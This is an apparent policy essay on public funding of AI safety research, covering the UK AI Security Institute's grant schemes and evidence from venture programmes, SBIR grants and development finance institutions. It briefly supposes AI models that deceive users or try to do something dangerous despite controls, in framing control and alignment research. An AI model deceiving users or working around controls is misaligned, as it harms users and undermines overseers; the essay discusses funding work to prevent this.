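# How governments should fund AI safety research organisations: lessons from public venture programmes, research grants and ARPA-style agencies

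## What do governments pay for when they fund AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The harm may come from an accident, from misuse, or from a system that pursues something its developers never intended. Governments began funding the field on a noticeable scale in 2023, when Britain set up the taskforce that later became the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a body inside the science ministry that tests AI models and funds outside research. Other governments then set up similar institutes. Much of the money pays for these institutes' staff and computers, and some goes to universities, non-profits and companies. Officials awarding this outside funding have had to decide how large the grants should be, how many groups to fund and for how long, although nobody has yet measured what works in this field.

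The best-known branch of AI safety research is alignment. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a February 2026 announcement from the AI Security Institute, uses the term for work on building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Other researchers measure what a model can do before someone misuses it (these tests are called evaluations), protect models from theft, or prepare banks, hospitals and power grids for AI failures.

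AI safety research mostly produces knowledge. For example, AISI compared the hacking skills of AI models that anyone can download with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use this gap to estimate roughly how long after a dangerous skill first appears anyone will be able to run it without a company's safeguards. AISI has also published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

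Other work is much further from use. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system called Scientist AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning, and the team trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The project may take years and may fail. A funder who judges both kinds of work by the same criteria will probably misjudge one of them.

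Four sorts of organisation do the research. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, which have the advantage of early access to the strongest models. University groups draw on fields from mathematics to economics. Non-profits such as LawZero work almost entirely on AI safety. Government institutes recruit from all three. The largest, AISI, has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies also see a need for outside research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British-run fund for outside researchers, and argued that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that independent groups can pursue ideas the large laboratories do not.

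### Why companies pay for too little of it

Economists explain the shortfall with the idea of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which its maker cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. Suppose a company could spend £10 million on a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. If the company publishes the method, every other developer can adopt it, and people who have never bought anything from the company benefit. If the total benefit is worth £50 million and the company's share is a tenth of that, the company would spend £10 million to gain £5 million. It therefore declines, although the benefit to society would be five times the cost. Keeping the method secret does not help much, because rivals' models then stay as dangerous as before.

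Jam Kraprayoon's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025), applies this reasoning to particular kinds of research. Companies have good reason to fix failures that their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a driverless car that crashes. Kraprayoon expects them to neglect fundamental work on why models develop unexpected abilities, because it is costly and earns little in the short term. Defending AI systems against hostile states takes years of development and has no clear buyer. When many AI agents from different firms interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable, so no firm has a strong reason to prevent such failures. Kraprayoon bases the argument on incentives and does not estimate how large the shortfall is.

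Public money for AI safety may sometimes only replace what companies would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. British ministers often say that distrust is one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and if they are right, companies have a commercial reason to make their models dependable. Philanthropists also fund safety research. The non-profit Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant for alignment research, with $108 million firm and $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. That grant is much larger than any public grant to an outside safety group described below. The public-good argument shows that markets alone will fund too little safety research, but whether an extra pound from the state adds a pound's worth of research depends on who receives it.

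### Ways of paying

Governments have seven main instruments, and they differ in who chooses the work and who loses if it fails.

- With a project grant, the government pays for one described piece of work over a fixed period, and the recipient owes it an honest effort and reports.
- With core funding, it pays for an organisation as a whole and leaves the managers to decide what to work on.
- Under a contract, it orders a defined service or product and can withhold payment if the supplier does not deliver.
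- With equity, it buys shares in a company and takes part in the gains and losses.
- With a prize, it names a goal in advance and pays whoever reaches it, so that everyone who falls short bears their own costs.
- Computing credits are prepaid time on a cloud provider's machines or on an AI company's models; they are useful for experiments and useless for paying salaries.
- In a government laboratory, the state employs the researchers itself.

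Kraprayoon would add the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if someone develops it. This suits tasks with clear technical targets, such as building a secure computing cluster for training large models, but an official would probably struggle to write one for a theory of why models deceive.

### The British schemes

Britain has published more detail than other governments, but even its figures make it hard to separate safety spending from general spending on AI. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists £240 million for AISI, about 0.4 per cent of the science ministry's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years from 2026/27. UKRI, the national research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI in general over four years, nearly seven times AISI's allocation. Its priorities include explainable AI and systems that keep a human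 in the loop, which may well help with safety, as well as edge computing and AI agents, which serve other purposes.

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on how AI affects infrastructure and public services. According to the *AI Safety Institute* notice from C2D3, a Cambridge research centre, the scheme offered seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months, with larger awards to follow in later rounds. AISI chose 20 projects. If each received the full £200,000, the scheme cost about £4 million.

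The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million, as reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out quite strict terms. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could ask for between £50,000 and £200,000. To meet the additionality test, they had to propose research that would not otherwise take place, though this relies largely on the applicants' own assessment. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but a new non-profit with no reserves may not be able to.

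The Alignment Project is larger and has a wider set of backers. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three forms of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment by private venture funds in companies that sell alignment products. The founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the AI company Anthropic, so the fund is only partly public money. ARIA is a British agency on the ARPA model, and its *Funded projects* describes a programme of its own, Safeguarded AI.

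In its grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute asked applicants how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how they can design systems that do not try in the first place. Researchers usually call the first problem control and the second alignment, and solving either would be useful even without solving the other.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's staff scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI on their plans, their budgets and their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment, and 60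 projects passed, about one in thirteen of all applications and six in ten of those shortlisted. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, for which *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025.

The same timetable scheduled funding decisions for November 2025. Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, although applicants may have heard earlier. By then OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several other funders had joined, and the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The winners worked in eight countries.

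LawZero's Scientist AI was among them; Bengio also sits on the Project's advisory board. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received support to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. Their questions include what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. With present methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, and they plan to test whether this lets developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. None of the three projects is likely to have a paying customer soon.

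In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised that a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's programme page, *The Alignment Project*, said applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer further academic grants. The page referred readers to AISI's general grants page, which in May had listed only two schemes, the Challenge Fund and the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Both were closed, the Challenge Fund since 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). No new call appears to have opened since May.

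AISI gave no reason. One possible explanation is that the first round used up the fund. In February the government described the £27 million as available for alignment research. In August AISI said it had already awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If the August statement is accurate, the average award was about £450,000 and a second round would have needed new money. This was the second time AISI had announced a further round and then, as far as its public notices show, not held it. The larger systemic safety awards have not appeared either. A research group that had kept two people on in the hope of a summer grant would have had to find their salaries elsewhere.

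### The October 2026 budget

Two months later, the government promised AISI itself an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the pledge followed a series of security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper converts the sum to $161 million, almost exactly the size of Resolution's one philanthropic grant. The Treasury said the money was for AISI's testing and research and for technical standards. It named no share for outside organisations, so the announcement leaves unclear whether the grant rounds will return.

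The business newspaper City AM counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms in *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), but most of that money is not for AI safety research. The government put £60 million into a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million into a centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems, both of which will use AI to defend against attackers. Another £60 million goes to the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys equity in promising British AI companies, whether or not they work on safety.

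The £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab is a borderline case of AI safety funding. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will apply AI to biology, and only part of its remit, the biological risks that AI itself makes worse, falls within AI safety. Its structure and funding are more relevant here than its subject. The government is setting it up as an independent non-profit and backing the whole organisation, which is close to core funding. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million, mainly in computing and model credits. Officials gave alignment researchers an average of perhaps £450,000 each, but they were evidently willing to give £100 million to a single new organisation in a neighbouring field.

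### The United States, Canada and the European Union

Comparable budget figures for national institutes outside Britain date from 2024, when *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, brought them together. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for 2024/25, from an allocation that Congress renews or cuts each year. Canada had set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years, a modest but predictable sum. The EU AI Office began with €46.5 million that the European Commission moved from existing budgets, though the Centre concluded that the office was not really an AI safety institute. The office enforces the EU's AI Act as well as studying models, so counting its whole budget as research funding would overstate Europe's spending on research.

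These sums paid chiefly for the institutes themselves, though the Canadian institute also supports outside researchers through its part in the Alignment Project. The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Kraprayoon's memo proposes to the federal government a fuller programme of quick small grants, prizes, flexible contracts and a fellowship costing about $40 million a year. Kraprayoon supports the quick grants by citing an earlier US scheme in which more than a tenth of projects led to transformative results.

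### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

These schemes are too new for governments to compare their results and copy the best one. The Alignment Project named its first grantees in February 2026. The Challenge Fund's official notice gave 1 April 2026 as the start date for its awards, and in May AISI still described the 20 systemic safety projects as under way. In a year, a team can hire a postdoctoral researcher and run some experiments, but it can rarely learn whether an idea about training or oversight holds up when other people try it on stronger models.

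AISI can report how many people applied and how many countries they came from, but those numbers measure demand for the money, not how well the 60 projects turned out. No one yet knows whether £27 million would have achieved more as 20 large grants or as 200 small ones, or how much of the work would have gone ahead without it. Other public funders have faced the same choices for decades, and researchers have tracked the results of government schemes that invest in young companies, research grants to scientists and small firms, and agencies modelled on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency. Many of the companies they studied had to please customers, which most AI safety groups do not, so each finding is useful to a body like AISI only if it holds despite that difference.

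## Why have so many public venture programmes failed?

Public venture programmes invest government money in young companies, or in the private funds that invest in them. Much like AISI, the officials who run these programmes must choose among small organisations with little track record, and much of the work they fund will come to nothing.

The best-known account of why these programmes fail is *The Boulevard of Broken Dreams*, a 2009 book by the Harvard economist Josh Lerner, who later condensed it into a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Lerner cites an estimate that a dollar of venture capital produces as much innovation as three dollars of ordinary corporate research, and he thinks governments helped to create Silicon Valley, Tel Aviv and Singapore as centres for new companies. But he says that for each intervention that worked, there were "dozens, even hundreds" of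 disappointments. He thinks most of them were predictable, because officials in very different countries kept making the same mistakes.

### Incompetence, capture and bad design

Lerner blames two weaknesses of government, incompetence and capture. Incompetent officials give money to the wrong people, or hand it out in a way that does harm. Capture happens when recipients, or their friends in government, steer a programme towards their own interests. Lerner cites research suggesting that competent programmes are more likely in rich countries with an English legal tradition, although several of his worst examples come from Britain, Australia and the United States.

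Lerner also lists design errors, which even honest and able officials can make. A venture fund needs many years to show results, but ministers often close programmes after a few because early returns are low or the promised jobs have not appeared. Governments also make programmes too small to change a large economy, or so large that investors have more money than good companies to spend it on. Some officials push money into industries or regions where private investors see nothing worth backing. Lerner would prevent this by requiring matching private funds, as Israel's Yozma programme did.

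Other problems appear once a programme is running. Fund managers and advisers often profit from it even if the companies they back go bankrupt. Few governments plan a proper evaluation. A bad programme can also be very hard to close, as Lerner points out, because the people who live off it lobby to keep it going.

An official could be criticised for closing a programme too early if she ends it, or for failing to close it if she doesn't. Whether she decides well depends on what she knows at the time, and without an evaluation a government cannot tell a slow programme from a bad one. AISI twice announced further grant rounds that do not appear to have taken place, and both times it was too early to know whether the first round had worked.

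### What went wrong in particular programmes

In the early 1960s the US Small Business Administration rushed and mismanaged the launch of Small Business Investment Companies, private funds that it licensed and helped to finance. By Lerner's account, it chartered hundreds of funds whose managers were incompetent or crooked. The rules contained many counterproductive requirements, and officials applied them inconsistently. Yet Lerner also credits the programme with laying the foundations of the modern American venture industry. Many early venture funds began inside it, and lawyers and data firms learned the trade by serving those funds before working for independent investors. The programme would probably have looked like a failure in 1965, but might have looked like a success twenty years later. A round of AI safety grants could likewise produce weak papers and still train people who do good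 work afterwards.

Australia's BITS programme, which began in 1999, paid incubators, firms that house and advise start-ups. Lerner says the incubators frequently took most of the subsidy by making the start-ups buy overpriced services from them. A launch notice, Scoop's *Technology Incubators receive funding in Australia*, contains no evidence of overcharging, but it describes an incubator offering start-ups a package of services, facilities and advice, which could easily help or exploit them depending on the price. The programme's incentives probably allowed this capture by an intermediary, since an incubator could earn its fees whether or not the start-up survived.

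The American CAPCO schemes, which Louisiana pioneered and other states copied, had a similar flaw, because investors received their tax relief when they put the money in. In ordinary venture capital, nobody gains much until someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange, so the investors, the fund manager and the founder all have a reason to make it succeed. CAPCO investors had already collected a large part of their reward, so they had less reason to care whether the companies succeeded. Lerner says these schemes largely missed their goals. SSTI, an American association for organisations that promote technology businesses, criticised his book sharply but passed this warning on to its members. Research grants have some of the same weakness, because the funder pays for effort and the grantee keeps the money even if the idea fails.

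Malaysia's BioValley is used as an example of a government building before it looks for demand, but accounts conflict over whether it was ever built. Lerner writes that a massive complex opened in 2005 and soon became known as the "Valley of the Bio-Ghosts". When the project began, the journalist David Cyranoski reported a plan to spend US$160 million over three years on three research institutes. The government was keeping the plan quiet, and some Malaysian researchers suspected that this was because a comparable information-technology project had missed its goals. Clinical Research Malaysia's *Malaysia’s biotech landscape finally starting to emerge* says that a planned 485-hectare park, due for completion in 2005, never materialised. If the park was never built, Malaysia may have lost much less money than the nickname suggests. The government may still have misjudged demand, but a cancelled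 building project is weaker evidence of that than an empty building.

#### Celltech

Britain's Celltech is harder to classify. The company began in 1980, largely with government money, to turn publicly funded biology into products. Lerner says that Labour and Conservative governments subsidised it and gave it exclusive rights, although its managers were clearly incapable of using them. A scientist who sat on its science council partly agrees, telling Web of Stories that it had the country's largest biotechnology research group and very few products. But Celltech did not collapse. Stansell's *U.K. Backing Lets Celltech Expand Base* reported that it had become Britain's leading independent biotechnology company. In 2004 the Belgian firm UCB agreed to buy it for about £1.5 billion, according to BioWorld.

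The price paid for Celltech does not show that the policy worked. Celltech had bought or merged with several other firms before the sale, so part of its value came from them. The state had also started selling its shares two decades earlier. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, lists two part-sales of the National Enterprise Board's holding, for £653,000 and £700,000.

The better criticism is of Celltech's exclusive rights, since one start-up could hardly develop everything useful that Britain's publicly funded biologists discovered. The Medical Research Council, which paid for much of their work, signed a new agreement with Celltech in November 1988, and a minister told Parliament that it did not oblige the council to give the company preferential treatment (Hansard). According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *History of technology transfer*, the council licensed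 patents on engineered antibodies to more than 40 companies, though it reserved some areas for Celltech. The council also gave a new firm, Cambridge Antibody Technology, exclusive rights to a narrower body of work. That firm helped to develop the arthritis drug Humira, whose total sales had passed $10 billion by the end of 2009.

So exclusive rights can work. Britain's mistake was probably giving one company first rights to a whole field. A government that let only one AI safety group study unreleased models would be taking a similar risk, however good the group was.

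#### Norway

Lerner's harshest criticism is of Norway, which he says squandered much of its oil wealth in the 1970s and 1980s on failing ventures and on ill-conceived businesses started by relatives of politicians and officials. Norway did use some of its oil income to keep ailing firms open, and manufacturing employment on the mainland fell by only 6 per cent between 1973 and 1985. Whether this spending was wasteful depends on whether ministers were trying to create new industries or to prevent unemployment. The charge that money went to relatives' businesses is more serious, but Lerner gives no names or sums in the paper to support it.

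His verdict also leaves out the oil industry. Ryggvik argues in *A Short History of the Norwegian Oil Industry* that early protection fostered skilled Norwegian oil companies and suppliers. According to World Oil (2016), the state company Statoil could match its foreign rivals within a few years, but it later managed close to 80 per cent of the country's petroleum activity, which may have harmed innovation. The Norwegian state seems to have wasted money on some companies during the same period in which it built up others that could compete abroad.

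### Are these failures a fair sample?

SSTI objected to Lerner's book within weeks of its publication. It argued that he had concluded too hastily, from a handful of anecdotes around the world, that no government can run public venture programmes well. Many people in SSTI's audience run programmes of the kind he criticises, so it was not a neutral reviewer.

This is an unfair description of what Lerner concludes. He names programmes that met their goals, and SSTI's own review quotes at length his advice on running one well, which would be pointless if he thought they all had to fail. It is largely right as a criticism of his evidence, though. Lerner does not list every public venture programme and count the failures, so "dozens, even hundreds" is an impression. Failures are also easier to find, because journalists will write about an empty biotechnology park, but hardly anyone writes about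 a fund that made modest returns and closed on schedule. Lerner is the main source for the stories of the American funds, the Australian incubators and the CAPCO schemes, and other accounts of BioValley, Celltech and Norway are more mixed than his.

The cases can therefore show how a programme goes wrong, but not how often. They are still useful for designing one. For example, a funder can reasonably forbid incubators from selling services to the companies they are supposed to help, even if it does not know what share of incubators overcharge.

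Another problem with counting failures is that private investors also have many. In *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?*, Andonov, Li and Smeets (2025) studied thousands of companies backed by public venture money. Fewer than half reached a successful sale or stock-market listing, which is comparable to the figures in other studies of venture capital.

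A public venture programme should be judged by what it achieves that would not have happened otherwise, so bankruptcies alone do not make it a failure. Suppose a government backs 20 companies and 15 of them close. The programme still succeeded if the other five would never have existed without the money and are worth more to the country than the whole programme cost. If all 20 thrive but private investors would have backed every one of them on the same terms, the programme has achieved almost nothing, even though the ministry can report excellent results.

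Under the test of additionality, a programme fails if the benefits that would not have happened without it are worth less than what it cost, counting any private investment it drove away. For AI safety research, those benefits include what other people learn from a project, even if its main idea turns out to be wrong. When a programme is judged also matters, since Lerner warns that governments have abandoned promising programmes because of low returns in the first few years.

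Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. Lerner suggests comparing applicants who narrowly won support with those who narrowly missed it, but notes that governments are often nervous about releasing data on rejected applicants. The two main statistical studies of public venture money had to use cruder comparisons.

### The Canadian labour funds

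Canada's labour-sponsored funds were venture funds sponsored by trade unions. They raised money from ordinary savers, who received a tax credit for investing. Lerner uses them as his example of a programme too large for its market. He says they backed mostly incompetent groups and drove out some of the most knowledgeable local investors.

Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh tested the second part of this in *Crowding out private equity* (2006), using Canadian data from 1977 to 2001. They expected the labour funds to be less profitable than private ones because the labour funds' managers had weaker incentives to look after investors' money, and the data were consistent with this. Their main and more surprising result was that the labour funds appeared to have displaced so much other venture capital that the total in Canada fell.

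A subsidy for venture capital can leave a country with less of it, probably because subsidised funds compete with private funds for deals. If a tax credit refunds 30 per cent of what a saver invests, someone who puts $100 into a labour fund breaks even when the fund pays back $70, whereas an investor in a private fund needs the full $100. The labour fund can therefore pay more for a share in the same company. Private funds lose deals or overpay for them, their returns fall, and the pension funds behind them invest elsewhere. Meanwhile, the labour funds may not be able to invest all the money they raise. In a separate survey, Cumming and MacIntosh discuss an unusually large stock of uninvested money in Canadian venture capital.

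A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) reports that similar regressions with data up to 2011 also pointed to crowding out. According to Investment Executive, the trade association CRVCA disagreed with Cumming and MacIntosh, citing a study by Gilles Duruflé in which labour funds had earned more than institutional venture funds over ten years. Another industry association had commissioned that study. Even if its figures are right, labour funds could have earned good returns and still displaced private money.

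A stronger reason for caution is that Canadian governments did not hand out the tax credits at random, so something else may have discouraged private investors at the same time. The finding that labour funds displaced some private money is still fairly convincing, partly because the mechanism is so simple. It is less certain that total investment shrank, since that depends on an estimate of how much private investors would otherwise have put in.

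AI safety funders compete for experienced researchers, although they do not bid against one another for shares. Resolution's donor held back part of its grant until Resolution could use it, evidently because an organisation can receive money faster than it can hire staff. If a government suddenly doubled the field's funding, part of the money would probably go on higher salaries for people already doing the work.

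### What 344 public investors did

Andonov and colleagues provide the best check on Lerner's anecdotes because they did not choose cases by their outcomes. They collected data on the venture investments of 344 development finance institutions, which are government-backed investors with a mandate to promote economic development, such as British International Investment and the European Investment Fund. Between 1995 and 2021, these institutions invested in about one in six of all venture deals, mostly through privately managed funds.

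Andonov and colleagues first compared the funds and companies these institutions chose with those conventional investors chose, allowing for region, industry and year. To compare growth, they paired each publicly backed company with a privately backed one that matched it on country, industry, investment stage and year, and was as close as possible in total assets. They followed the pairs from three years before the investment to ten years after it. The table shows how the public institutions differed from conventional investors, with any figures in percentage points.

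| | Developed economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Backing a manager's first fund | Less likely | 9.6 points less likely (71% of all funds were first funds) |
| Backing companies at the earliest stage | 3 points less likely | 3 points less likely (12% of all deals were at this stage) |
| Backing high-tech companies | 2 points less likely | No more likely |
| Backing industries with wide public benefits, such as clean technology | No difference | 4.5 points more likely (30% of all companies were in them) |
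| Company raises another round of investment | No difference | 4.3 points more likely (56% of all companies did) |
| Company's growth in jobs and patents | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Governments created these institutions largely to take risks that private investors avoid, but on most measures the institutions took fewer risks than private investors did. They did more good in poorer countries, where private capital is scarcer. In rich countries, the only clear sign that they reached people the market neglected was that they were somewhat more likely to back funds with women among the managers. They were also poor at attracting private money. In rich and poorer countries alike, the companies they backed later received more from other public institutions and less from conventional investors.

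The companies these institutions backed did about as well as similar privately backed ones, which doesn't look like the incompetence in Lerner's stories. But many of them, at least in rich countries, might have found private money anyway. The institutions may instead have picked companies that private investors had overlooked and brought them up to the usual standard, but this is less likely because the two groups also had similar records before the investment. Andonov and colleagues leave the question open and do not claim to have measured cause and effect, because investors choose companies for many reasons that no database records.

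In the January 2025 version of the study, Andonov and colleagues counted 429 institutions in 72 countries and reached much the same conclusions. The agreement adds only limited support, since both versions report the same 2,770 funds and 33,106 deals. The earlier version reported that funds with public money did not lead to more follow-on funds from the same managers, while the later one found that they led to 14 to 18 per cent fewer. In developing economies, that gap disappeared after adjusting for fund performance.

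Lerner's list of errors omits excessive caution, which his main remedy could make worse. If officials fund only what private investors will also fund, they will avoid some foolish projects but also pay for work that would have happened without them. The risk is greater in AI safety, where most research has no private investors. The nearest substitutes are philanthropists and the AI companies, and a government that followed their choices would mostly give more money to groups that already have some.

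Some institutions were more cautious than others. Nearly half belonged to banks, and these were less likely than independent ones to support new fund managers or very young companies. Regional and city institutions did worse than national ones on several measures, perhaps because they had fewer companies to choose from and faced less public scrutiny. Institutions that picked companies themselves backed more early-stage and high-tech firms, and their companies later attracted more private money and were no less likely to reach a sale or listing. Andonov and colleagues add that only a few institutions have the expertise to invest this way. A ministry that wants to fund risky safety research would probably need to hire people who can judge it, and keep the budget away from an agency whose staff have spent their careers avoiding bad loans.

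## Which public grants to small firms have worked?

The economist Sabrina Howell made Lerner's comparison of narrow winners and narrow losers for Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the main US programme of research grants and contracts for small firms. The Department of Energy never publishes its rankings of losing applicants, but Howell could use them because she worked for the department unpaid.

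Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982. Eleven federal agencies must spend a fixed share of their budgets for outside research on it, and in 2017 they paid out about $2.5 billion. For-profit firms can apply if they are based in the United States, are majority American-owned and have fewer than 500 employees. They do not need matching funds, and the government takes no equity.

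SBIR pays in two phases. By the end of the period Howell studied, a first-phase grant from the Department of Energy was worth up to $150,000 and paid for about nine months of work to test whether an idea was feasible. The firm received a lump sum, and the department did not monitor the firm's spending. A firm that showed progress could then apply for a second-phase grant of up to $1 million, spread over two years, for a larger demonstration. The legal limits are now $305,000 and $2 million, according to *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (2026), an article by Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern in the US policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Congress renewed the programme in April 2026 after letting it lapse for more than six months.

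### Comparing winners with near-winners

Simply comparing SBIR winners with losers would prove little, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with. Earlier researchers tried to correct for this but reached different conclusions. According to *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), Lerner found that the programme's early winners grew faster than similar firms, while Wallsten used data from the same period and concluded that the grants had displaced private money.

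Howell used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it. The department held a separate competition for each topic, such as solar-powered desalination. On average, about ten firms entered each competition, and an official ranked them using written reviews from outside experts. A different office then decided how many grants to award, usually one or two, so the official did not know the cut-off when ranking the firms.

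Suppose the office can afford two grants. The firm ranked second gets $150,000 and the firm ranked third gets nothing, though a slightly bigger budget would have funded both. The two firms may differ in some important way, but such differences should average out over hundreds of competitions. If the lowest-ranked winners go on to do much better than the highest-ranked losers, the grant is the likely cause.

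The method fails if firms or officials can move a firm across the cutoff. Howell therefore checked the firms' characteristics before the award and found no jump at the cutoff in age, location, patents or venture capital. She also excluded firms that had already won a grant from the same part of the department.

### What $150,000 did

A first-phase grant from the US Department of Energy raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent, with most of the increase coming within two years. *Financing Innovation*, in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Howell 2017), also reports that the chance roughly doubled. Howell's report to the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), found that winners had about 19 per cent more employees than they would otherwise have had, and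 about two and a half times as many patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Winners were also more likely to earn revenue eventually (63 per cent, up from 52), but this result is weaker because Howell could not tell whether a firm's first sale came before or after its grant.

The grant helped young firms most. It raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 17 percentage points for firms less than three years old, compared with less than 5 points for firms aged ten or more. Its effect was also larger in new industries such as solar and wind than in coal and gas, and larger in years when venture capital was scarce. These results fit the idea that the grants helped firms with good projects that could not raise money elsewhere.

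The grants more likely helped firms because they used the money to show that their technology worked than because investors saw an award as a seal of approval. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes electricity from ocean waves, won a first-phase grant in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive thought the tests had helped. Howell doubts the seal-of-approval explanation because the department's rankings barely predicted which firms would later attract investors. A firm that came first did no better than one that only just won. Investors therefore had little reason to take an award as proof of quality, and nearly all of the thirty or so venture capitalists she interviewed said they did not. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The causal effects of R&D grants*, applied the same method to European grants and also found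 large gains in investment and patenting, which came from the money rather than the prestige of winning.

The uninformative rankings should worry anyone who funds research. Officials could not rank the firms usefully, even though outside scientists had reviewed the proposals and many described physical devices that could be built and tested. AISI's staff also had to score alignment proposals, and there is no obvious reason to think they found it easier.

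### Why the $1 million grants did so little

The second-phase grant was more than six times as large, but Howell found almost no benefit from it. Her estimates of its effect on venture capital were small, imprecise and mixed in sign, and she found no clear effect on jobs, wages or revenue. Winners produced about twice as many citation-weighted patents as losing applicants. However, each competition had too few applicants for Howell to account for their rank, so if officials picked the better firms, the grant's true effect on patents is smaller.

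Howell's explanation is that many of the best firms never applied for a second grant. Of the first-phase winners, 37 per cent did not apply, and 19 per cent of these raised venture capital within two years of their first award. Among firms that did apply, 8 per cent of winners and 9 per cent of losers raised venture capital in that time. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell blames the eligibility rules. A firm could not apply if outside investors owned more than half of it, or if it had changed its business strategy. The rules therefore excluded start-ups that had used the first grant to attract investors, or had learned from it to make something else.

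Besides the rules, paperwork also discouraged firms from applying for a second grant. Founders told Howell it was so heavy that a firm with private money often did not bother. Other firms presumably did not apply because their idea had failed. A second grant might not have helped the firms that had already found investors, since $1 million from the government might only have replaced private money.

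In 2012 the department spent about $112 million on 111 second-phase grants. Howell calculated that the same money would have bought about 750 more first-phase grants, and she estimates that this would have multiplied the programme's effect on venture capital by at least two and a half. In her 2019 report she warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because some firms may apply for the first-phase grant only in the hope of getting the larger second-phase one.

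### Letting applicants choose the topic

In both phases, the Department of Energy chose the topics. The US Air Force, which has its own large SBIR programme, has also let applicants choose, so researchers could study the effect. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

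*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition, which used the same scoring system. Three evaluators marked each proposal independently, and the budget determined how high a score a firm needed to win. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. Outcome data ran to early 2023. The table shows the effect of winning a first-phase award of each kind, in percentage points.

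| Outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Later venture capital | Up 12 points | No clear effect |
| Any later patent | Up 8.9 points | Possibly lower |
| A highly original patent | Up 7 points | No clear effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Probably more likely |

The open awards did better than the conventional ones, although they were smaller (about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine). The margins of error are wide, so the exact estimates may well be off, but the gap between the two programmes appeared in many different analyses. Conventional awards had not worked before 2018 either, so their poor results were not simply due to the open competitions drawing away the best applicants.

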